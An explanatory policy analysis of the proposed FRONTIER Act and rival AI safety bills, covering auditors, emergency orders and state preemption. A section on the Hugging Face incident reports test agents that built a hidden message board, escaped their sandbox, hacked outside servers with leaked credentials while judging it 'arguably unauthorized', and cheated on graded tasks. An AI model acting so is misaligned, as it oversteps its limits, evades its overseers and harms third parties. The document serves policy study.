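The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the rules for frameworks and for IVOs, decide which changes to a model require a new report, and set up the channels for reporting incidents. The bill creates this office in one line of its definitions section. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares that line with the June draft. That draft gave most of the same work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal office that tests AI models. It also authorized $100 million a year for the center through fiscal year 2029 and let the center pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. The July bill authorizes no money and grants no special hiring power, and its registration fees can cover only the cost of registration.

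Congress could still fund the office through its annual spending bills, but the 180-day deadline looks unrealistic because the office would first have to find a leader and staff. Parshall calls the Under Secretary "an at-will appointee with no budget". The Secretary of Commerce would fill the post without Senate confirmation, which might be faster but would leave the Under Secretary with little independence.

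### How an IVO gets a license and a client

An organization that wants to become an IVO applies to the Under Secretary with a plan. The plan sets out the tests and methods the organization would use to judge a developer's safeguards, how it would prescribe corrective actions and check that the developer had carried them out, how it would keep its methods current, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary may license the organization only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on these decisions.

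Each very large developer then hires a licensed IVO of its choice. The developer must promptly give the IVO access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information the IVO reasonably needs. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any material limits on its access in its report.

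The IVO judges whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards acceptably mitigate catastrophic risk, including for models used only internally. It decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It sends each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot withhold or soften bad findings before the government sees them. The company must also publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

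This process could take years to begin. If the bill became law in mid-2027, the licensing rules would be due around the end of that year, and the Under Secretary might license the first IVO in mid-2028. Developers would have a year from that first license, until mid-2029, to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until the end of 2029. The bill sets no deadline for issuing the first license, and the duty to hire an IVO would never start if nobody qualified.

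Supporters like the system because it does not fix today's safety tests in law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes" in *What They’re Saying*, a collection of statements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In the same collection, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued that outside evaluation would build expertise quickly and show what companies do with their models internally. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, under which the government would set goals and licensed private regulators would compete to meet them.

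A company chooses and pays the IVO that judges it, which could compromise the IVO's independence. King expects competition to reward quality, since no developer would want an IVO with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer might also prefer a lenient one, and with about five possible clients in the market, an IVO that lost one over a harsh report could lose a fifth of its potential business. The credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008 also took fees from the firms whose products they rated.

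The main protection against this is that the Under Secretary must revoke the license of any IVO that loses its independence, departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work, or verifies models that turn out not to meet the standard. The rules must also cover conflicts of interest and funding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report each year on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry.

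Lawsuits would put little pressure on IVOs. A licensed IVO is immune from claims over catastrophic harm from a model it assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some immunity, perhaps nobody would take on the work, since one disaster could bankrupt any IVO. But the immunity means that whether IVOs are "accountable for real-world outcomes", as Freedman describes, depends almost entirely on an unfunded office's willingness to revoke licenses.

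### The 30 days after a critical report

Suppose that on 1 March a company receives an IVO report that finds its protection of model weights too weak and recommends letting fewer employees copy them.

By 15 March, 14 days later, the company must describe in writing to the IVO what it has done or intends to do to carry out the recommendation. The IVO then has seven days, until 22 March at the latest, to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By 31 March, 30 days after receiving the original report, the company must send the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the main findings and the IVO's opinion.

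If an IVO concludes between regular reports that its earlier approval no longer holds, for example because a model has developed an unexpected ability, it must file a supplemental report within seven days. The company then has seven days to reply, and the IVO has seven more to give its opinion. Both documents must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days of the company receiving the supplemental report.

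### Whether a developer can decline a correction

Suppose the company replies on 15 March that it will not cut anyone's access, because that would slow its research. The IVO calls the reply inadequate, and the company sends that opinion to the Under Secretary on time.

A company that declines a recommended correction does not appear to break the law, because refusal is not among the violations that carry the $1 million daily penalty under section 5(p)(2) of the House text. Those violations include failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing the deadlines for replies and reports, refusing a special assessment ordered by the Under Secretary, failing to publish the assessment report, and making a material misrepresentation or omission in the post-assessment report. A company that refused every correction on 15 March would therefore owe nothing, while one that accepted them all but replied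 a day late, on 16 March, could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

The sponsors seem to have foreseen that companies might refuse to make corrections. An IVO whose client's models fall short can keep its license if it identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction, and can show that the failure occurred because the company did not make that correction. The bill includes no penalty for a company that ignores the IVO's recommendation.

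A government lawyer could still argue that the company must act on the recommendations. Section 5(b) refers to "corrective action obligations under this section", which implies that such obligations exist. The company's written reply must also describe what it is doing "to implement" the recommendations, which could mean that it has to do something. But these are weak grounds for a fine of up to $1 million a day. Courts generally expect Congress to state clearly what conduct it is punishing, and the more natural reading is that the company only has to report its response, whatever it is.

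The duty to follow the framework is sometimes a stronger basis for enforcement. If the company's own framework already promised to limit access to the weights, ignoring the recommendation would also break that promise, which section 4 penalizes. The Under Secretary could also add a common safeguard to the minimum requirements for all frameworks. Neither route would help when an IVO recommends something specific to one company that goes beyond both its framework and the federal minimum, which is when an outside expert's advice would be most useful.

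If a company refused to make a recommended correction, the recommendation would still normally appear in the published report, unless the company could justify redacting it, and could become evidence in a later lawsuit. The Under Secretary could order further assessments to check on the correction, but federal officials could not require it without an emergency order. If the IVO thought that the shortfall posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue such an order.

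Section 3(c)(4) might narrow this gap. It requires the Under Secretary's rules on IVOs to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Elsewhere the bill uses "corrective action" for changes a developer makes, so the Under Secretary could argue that this clause allows rules on when a developer must accept a recommendation.

The clause may only mean that an IVO must fix its own failings or face revocation, since it appears in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, and only IVOs have licenses to lose. Rep. Lori Trahan's office also described the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow" and did not mention a power to make corrections mandatory. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the Under Secretary would have to persuade a court that the broader reading is better.

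Even if the Under Secretary could lawfully write a rule requiring a developer to make a correction, it would be difficult to enforce. The penalties in section 5(p)(2) apply to violations of particular parts of section 5, not to violations of a rule under section 3(c)(4), so a developer that ignored the rule would face no listed fine. The attorney general can seek an injunction to enforce "the provisions of this section", which also means section 5.

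## The July bill's emergency orders and its override of state laws

Section 8 of the July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Section 9 would bar states from adding their own rules on three frontier safety subjects. This ban, which never expires, replaced the June draft's broader three-year ban on state laws about AI development.

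### What would justify an emergency order

An emergency order could stop a developer from training a model, releasing it to customers, or using it inside the company. The House text also allows the Secretary to issue narrower orders that restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access, or that forbid use of a model unless particular safeguards are in place. An order could therefore leave a chatbot running while cutting off a version that can operate other computers.

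The Secretary must find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and give the facts and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who never did could skip the assessment.

The bill does not make clear how close the danger must be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is only the risk of a disaster, so a model that could plausibly help someone build a biological weapon arguably presents one already. The Secretary could then suspend almost any model with a material catastrophic risk, and the word "imminent" would add nothing. A company would reply that the disaster itself must be close. Both arguments would be reasonable,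 because courts try to give every word some effect but also follow a statute's definitions, even odd ones.

The finding also leaves out the benefits that an IVO must weigh. A model could pass its IVO assessment because its benefits exceed its catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could still suspend it if that risk was imminent.

The Secretary doesn't have to act, however strong the evidence. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement. Bullock observed in July that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

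Some warnings might never reach the Secretary. IVOs must refer imminent catastrophic risks to the Secretary, but only companies in the top tier need an IVO. Smaller developers send their incident reports to the Under Secretary, who has no duty to pass them on.

### From a provisional order to a court

Every emergency order starts as a provisional one, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary determination, before making the formal finding. The developer normally gets notice first and a chance to be heard and to fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the Secretary can skip the notice but must explain why in writing and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards.

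If a developer receives a provisional order on 1 June, the order takes effect at once, and the developer has 10 days, until 11 June, to ask for an expedited hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 11 July to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary must show the company all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. A hearing officer can run the hearing, but the Secretary, who issued the order, makes the decision.

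The provisional order lapses on 16 July, 45 days after it began. An earlier hearing could end it sooner, because the order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, but cannot do so while a hearing request is undecided. If the Secretary misses that deadline, they cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts.

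A final order lasts 90 days, so one issued on 15 July would end on 13 October. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, and the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, but each one requires a new finding. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets its conditions or the danger has passed. If a developer asks the Secretary to lift an order, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

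Before a final order, a court could review the provisional order only on a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. After a final order, the company could sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge would have to set a schedule within 10 days and could overturn an order that is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under this deferential standard, the judge would check whether the Secretary considered the evidence and explained the decision rationally, but would not decide whether it was right. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the judge suspended it.

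A Secretary could also let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one. The company might then lose up to 45 days of sales on thin evidence and never get to argue the facts before a judge. The public might not hear about it, because the Secretary must publish only final orders, but four congressional committees must receive a copy of every order within three days.

### Copies, successors and penalties

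An order would achieve little if the developer could release a slightly altered model the next day. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order therefore also covers versions made by fine-tuning the model, compressing it or merging it with another one. It also covers later models if their training relies substantially on the suspended model's outputs or weights. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts with them, which would probably include a cloud company that sells access to the model.

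Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are harder to stop. A stranger who runs a downloaded copy is not acting together with the developer. An order could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but it would not apply to copies already downloaded.

The fine for violating an order could be up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that ignored an order for 30 days could owe $300 million, or $600 million if a judge treated customer access and internal use as two violations. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter exceeded $300 million every two days. If most of a company's sales came from the suspended model, paying the fine could be cheaper than obeying the order.

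Anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to 10 years in prison, which is harder than a fine to treat as a business expense. The US attorney general can also seek an injunction, which the judge must grant if a violation is proven, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. The company can't defend itself in that case by arguing that a final order was invalid, and must bring its own lawsuit to challenge the order.

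An order must also describe a corrective action if one could end the imminent danger. For example, if outsiders had broken into the system that stores a model's weights, the order might describe the security changes needed before the model could be used again. The Secretary can issue an order even if there is no known correction. If there is one, the Secretary can forbid use of the model until the developer makes it, so the July bill already lets federal officials force a correction in an emergency.

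### The only federal route

Section 8(l) makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on those grounds is unenforceable, and the developer can sue to block it. Another law can authorize such a restriction only if it expressly refers to section 8.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bullock wrote that in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable from the public entirely. He objected that the government had relied on powers not designed for frontier AI and had given the company no due process. Six days later, two of the bill's sponsors, Obernolte and Franklin, joined two Democrats in asking the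 department about its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Section 8 of the bill would settle most of those questions in advance.

Section 8(l) might not have stopped the June controls, though, because it applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for a restriction. Commerce could have said that it wanted to keep an advantage over foreign rivals, and a judge might have accepted that as a separate ground. Oddly, officials could therefore have more freedom under other laws to restrict a moderately dangerous model than an extremely dangerous one. A broad reading of "imminent" would also give the Commerce Secretary more power and every other agency less.

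### Three subjects closed to the states

Section 9 bars state and local governments from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- **Risk transparency:** what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, including their safety policies and test results
- **Outside auditing:** assessment or certification of how developers handle catastrophic risks, including any rule that they need such approval before releasing a model
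- **Incident reporting:** reports to a government body about safety or security incidents and other events that bear on catastrophic harm

Rep. Lori Trahan's office described the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and closely related laws. The clause would also block much of what other state legislatures are considering. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes similarly structured bills in Michigan and in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state.

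The word "new" makes the clause less certain than the sponsors probably intended. California could argue that SB 53's duties, which took effect in January 2026, are not new. Even King, who supports the bill, describes it as preempting "new state rules". "New" could also mean additional to the federal duties, which would let a state keep enforcing any requirement that matched a federal one. Companies would argue that the words "adopt or enforce" cover existing laws, since a ban on enforcement is mainly useful against them.

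Like the June draft's bar, the ban protects developers that have no federal duties. A state could not require a catastrophic risk plan from a company that trains its models with just under 10^26 operations, and federal law would not require one either.

The incident reporting clause goes further, because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" whether or not they are catastrophic. Brad Carson warned in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, that drafting problems could extend the preemption to laws about AI safety for patients and consumers. This clause seems the most likely to have that effect, though its heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", would give states some basis for reading it more narrowly.

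### What the states kept

Section 9 has four exceptions. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. They could regulate how businesses and individuals use or deploy AI, as long as they put no duties on developers about training, testing or releasing models. They could also protect minors from harm by AI systems and set rules for their own agencies' purchase and use of AI.

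These examples show how the ban and its exceptions would probably apply:

| State requirement | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A frontier developer must publish its plan for catastrophic risks | Blocked |
| A developer must report any failure of a model's safety features | Probably blocked |
| A hospital must report errors made by the AI it uses | Allowed |
| A chatbot company must check users' ages | Allowed |
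| State agencies may buy only models that have passed an audit | Allowed |
| A developer may not release a model that can design a pathogen | Unclear |

The last example is unclear because section 9 overrides state law on only three subjects, and a direct ban on releasing a dangerous model arguably isn't one of them. A company would argue that the exception for deployment laws excludes duties on developers about release, and that a state ban would conflict with the federal system of emergency orders. If the state won, the bill would have blocked the mildest state laws while allowing the most intrusive. The question is mostly theoretical for now. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a way to shut a model down, but CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

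State whistleblower laws would probably survive too, since section 9 covers what a developer discloses, not what its employees do. That matters because the July bill has no whistleblower protections of its own.

State attorneys general who opted in could also help enforce the federal act. They would receive incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and IVO reports. They could challenge excessive redactions and sue for injunctions and civil penalties. California's attorney general, for instance, would lose the power to enforce SB 53 but could sue OpenAI for breaking the promises in its federally required framework.

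The US attorney general would have more power than the states in these cases. A state would normally have to give notice before suing, and the US attorney general could join the case and appeal. As in the June draft, a federal suit over the same violations would block or pause the state's suit. States would have no role in enforcing emergency orders.

State attorneys general might also have trouble getting started, because they opt in "pursuant to" regulations that the bill allows the Under Secretary to write but doesn't require. An administration that disliked state enforcement could choose not to write the regulations, and the states would then have to persuade a court that they could opt in anyway.

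### How people responded

Reactions were much warmer than in June. Bullock, who had thought the June draft would do more harm than good, called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but said it had some flaws and would be hard to pass. Bullock had said that a one-for-one replacement of state frontier safety rules with federal ones would be a reasonable compromise. The July bill comes fairly close to that, except in its treatment of smaller developers and ordinary incidents.

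Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft but backed the bill. Nicholas Garcia, its senior policy counsel, called it the "best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Trahan said the sponsors had taken the group's criticisms seriously. Her office claimed that preemption now covered "only the catastrophic-risk issues the federal framework itself addresses", which is a slight overstatement given the wording on incident reports.

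Other supporters expressed reservations in statements that Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected. Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode AI found the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft but said that important issues remained. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now considered it the strongest federal frontier bill so far, though not perfect. Trahan's office chose which statements to include, so they are not a fair sample of opinion. In Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), the Alliance for Secure AI, which had opposed the June draft, took the bill as a sign that lawmakers had moved beyond abstract debate.

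OpenAI backed the bill in September, when a top executive endorsed its plan for outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. TechNet welcomed the bill's introduction as part of "the continued evolution of the conversation", which falls short of an endorsement. In June, before the bill existed, Anthropic urged Congress to leave state AI rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks, and to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). The July bill tries to address catastrophic risks and require independent tests, but Anthropic could still decide that it isn't rigorous enough.

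State officials' best-known objection, a bipartisan letter against the June draft's preemption, also predates the bill. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed it, according to King, and it is unclear how many of them the July changes satisfied. King thinks the new scope is about right, because contradictory state rules could force a company to build separate products for different states or withdraw from some. The existing frontier laws don't seem to create that problem, since a company with two deadlines for an incident report can satisfy both by meeting the earlier one.

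In statements that Rep. Jay Obernolte's office published, Peters repeated the sponsors' argument against a patchwork of state laws. Subramanyam was less enthusiastic, calling the bill "not perfect" but stressing that the country needed one that could pass this Congress. Even committee approval would not have guaranteed a floor vote. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

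### What happens if the federal duties are late or fall in court

Section 9 has no delayed start, so states would lose their powers on the day the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish their frameworks and hire an auditor, and the federal systems for incident reports and IVO assessments would also take time to set up. For up to a year, there might be no state or federal law requiring a company to publish a safety plan. Most companies would probably leave their existing plans online, but they would be free to weaken them.

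Carson made this one of ARI's main objections, along with the lack of an expiry date. AVERI, which otherwise praised the bill, also wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) instead proposed federal minimum standards that states could exceed. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

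The July bill has no clause that ties section 9's override of state laws to the federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, the override might survive and permanently leave nobody with the power to require what SB 53 requires today.

The transparency duties are probably the most vulnerable, because a company could argue that making it publish its opinions about risk violates the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that a similar argument would probably succeed against part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. The government would reply that frontier safety reports are mostly factual and concern a product's safety, where courts allow more compelled disclosure. Confidential incident reports should be easier to defend.

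If a court struck down the transparency duties, it would have to decide whether Congress would have wanted section 9 without them. Under Supreme Court precedent, courts generally presume that the rest of a statute stands, even if Congress didn't address the question. The states would have good evidence against that presumption. The Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws that offered almost nothing in return, and the sponsors' summary of section 9 describes it as matching preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies". But a judge might give that summary little weight, and if only some of the duties were struck down, companies could argue that Congress would still have wanted section 9 in exchange for the rest.

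An ordinary severability clause would make things worse for the states, because it is meant to keep the rest of a law, including its preemption of state laws, in force when a court strikes down part of it. The states would need a sentence that ends preemption on any subject where a court has blocked the federal duties. Neither Trahan nor Obernolte appears to have responded publicly to this objection.

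## AI incidents and competing drafts, July to October 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into another company during a test. Two days later, Obernolte, Trahan and their colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. That summer, several House members cited the intrusion when they called for stronger rules. By October, the FRONTIER Act was competing with a "kill switch" bill in the House, a draft in the Senate, and a draft written by Anthropic.

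### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of its 898 tasks, a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. The models worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity, in order to measure their full ability.

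Most of the hacking came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a longer account from 26 August, the trouble began during training runs in May. Agents, which are separate running copies of a model, found that they could leave files for one another in Artifactory and used it as a message board. They also found a way to make Artifactory send requests to the internet for them.

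An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how much it mattered. They rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

On 10 July an agent shared 14 Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed online. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for ExploitGym answers. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued.

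The agents gained nothing by it. Most had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating but reasoned that the grading software would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version didn't do. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It concluded that agents with no safe way to give up had turned to riskier methods.

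Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and its staff linked the alert to the attack a day later. OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident" in July and a "warning shot" in August. It said the events had not affected its customers' data, and promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning.

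The July bill would probably have required OpenAI to report all this to the Commerce Department, because loss of control is a critical safety incident even during a test. But the 72-hour deadline starts when a developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred, and OpenAI went public about two days after its alert. Federal officials would have learned of the break-in sooner only if the late May sighting had already given OpenAI reason to believe an incident had occurred.

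The bill's outside assessments might have helped more, since they cover models a company uses only internally. An IVO that examined OpenAI's sandboxes in June could have recommended cutting Artifactory off from the internet. But under the July text, OpenAI could apparently have declined without penalty, and an emergency order would have required proof of an imminent catastrophic risk.

### The kill switch bill

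Lieu, whose House Democratic commission had rejected the June draft, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Their announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), said that the bill "addresses the problems" caused by the Hugging Face incident. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* pointed out that the bill's text has a 13 July time stamp, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

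The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that offer others an AI system built with more than $100 million worth of computing and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running, and shut it down completely. They would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. A covered incident is any of the following:

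- a model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take "proportionate" action, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

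The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act before any harm occurs, but only against an imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act covers much smaller incidents, including some that harm nobody, but Homeland Security could act only after they happen. "Proportionate" action might include repairing a weak safeguard. But if an auditor found the weakness before anything went wrong, neither House bill would let federal officials order the repair unless the danger was imminent.

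The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the Hugging Face incident, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the exclusion stops applying once a model leaves the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it had nothing to report.

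The two bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as written. The July FRONTIER Act lets another law restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk only if that law expressly refers to its section on emergency orders, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't. A company could therefore challenge a shutdown order from Homeland Security by arguing that only the Secretary of Commerce had the power to issue it.

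In an opinion article, Lieu used the June export controls on Anthropic's models as his main example. He wrote that the government had "no graduated options" between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. The corrective orders that Trahan proposed in November would be a graduated option, but this does not show that she took the idea from Lieu.

Besides OpenAI's case, there were four tests in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Meta and Google also confirmed intrusions by their models, as reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this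 year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu said on 6 August that Congress had to pass the Kill Switch Act this year because models were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies".

### Containment language and a markup that didn't come

The Hugging Face incident led Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, to seek a change to the bill. He signed a letter on 10 August asking OpenAI for more information, and discussed the bill two weeks later at a public event in Washington. He said that the bill already assumed a lot of work on containment, but that he now wanted explicit guidelines in the text, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

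The July text leaves containment mostly to developers' own frameworks and to IVOs, and no provision specifies how a company must isolate a model during a test. But detailed instructions would be hard to write into a statute. OpenAI's sandboxes already blocked direct internet access, and the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw. Requiring developers to test their sandboxes or keep package stores off the internet might have helped, but Congress would struggle to keep such rules current. Subramanyam seemed aware of the difficulty, because he was still asking for advice on how to turn containment practices into law.

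The September markup that Subramanyam wanted does not appear to have happened. LegiScan still listed the bill as pending in Energy and Commerce in early September, and there is no sign of a later committee vote. Subramanyam does not appear to have published any containment language either.

In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was also working on a rival AI safety bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources on 10 September who said this was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. People close to a negotiation have reasons to overstate their bill's chances, but Thune's involvement was an advantage because the majority leader largely decides what the Senate votes on. The FRONTIER Act had no comparable backer in either chamber.

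### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft turned the policy framework the company had promoted since June into legislative text. In June, Anthropic had asked Congress to leave state AI rules alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, so the draft showed what federal rules the company would accept in exchange for overriding state ones.

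The draft has a lot in common with the July bill. Both are concerned with risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Both require outside evaluators, let the developer pay them, and give them 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger. The main differences are in how much power the government would have:

| | July FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
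|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Commerce licenses them and can revoke a license | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | Commerce issues an order, and a court can review it later | Commerce must first persuade a federal court |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Overrides rules on the same subjects, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

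Bullock predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Developers could also shop for a lenient evaluator under the July bill, but that evaluator could lose its license. Anthropic's draft also gives Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or to decide what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI told Hashim that a bill that overrides state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

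To block a model, Commerce would have to make its own case to the court, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft made Nathan Calvin of Encode AI "viscerally angry". He objected that it does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

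Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days of the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted his reply at length. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, and compared the draft to how the government already handles urgent workplace dangers. But he conceded that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

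Mowshowitz answered that even in workplace cases a judge can issue a temporary order before the company is notified, and that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted officials to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

Anthropic has some reason to worry about abuse, since the June export controls forced it to take its two most powerful models offline without a hearing. The July bill also gives developers little protection, because a company could wait up to 45 days before it could dispute the facts before a judge. Congress could fix that by letting an order take effect at once and giving the company a prompt court hearing. Anthropic's draft instead keeps the model available until the government wins, which is a poor arrangement if the danger is imminent.

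**State laws.** Both texts override laws such as SB 53 and leave child safety laws alone. But the July bill leaves it unclear whether a state could directly ban the release of a dangerous model, and Anthropic's draft is written to prevent state legislatures and courts from doing so. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder than it is today to get a court order against a frontier model.

The draft also bars every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. Both statements could be true if the bar, like the one in the July bill, applies only to restrictions based on catastrophic risk.

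Anthropic's draft was stronger than the July bill in a few places. Hashim, who otherwise condemned the draft, praised its provisions on company security, containment failures, and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. The draft therefore included some version of the containment language that Subramanyam was still looking for.

Cimino called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He wanted to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds, which Anthropic had taken from California law. But he warned that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI bill that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. Trahan's revision would need votes from some of those members.

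## The November revision: federal orders to correct inadequate safeguards

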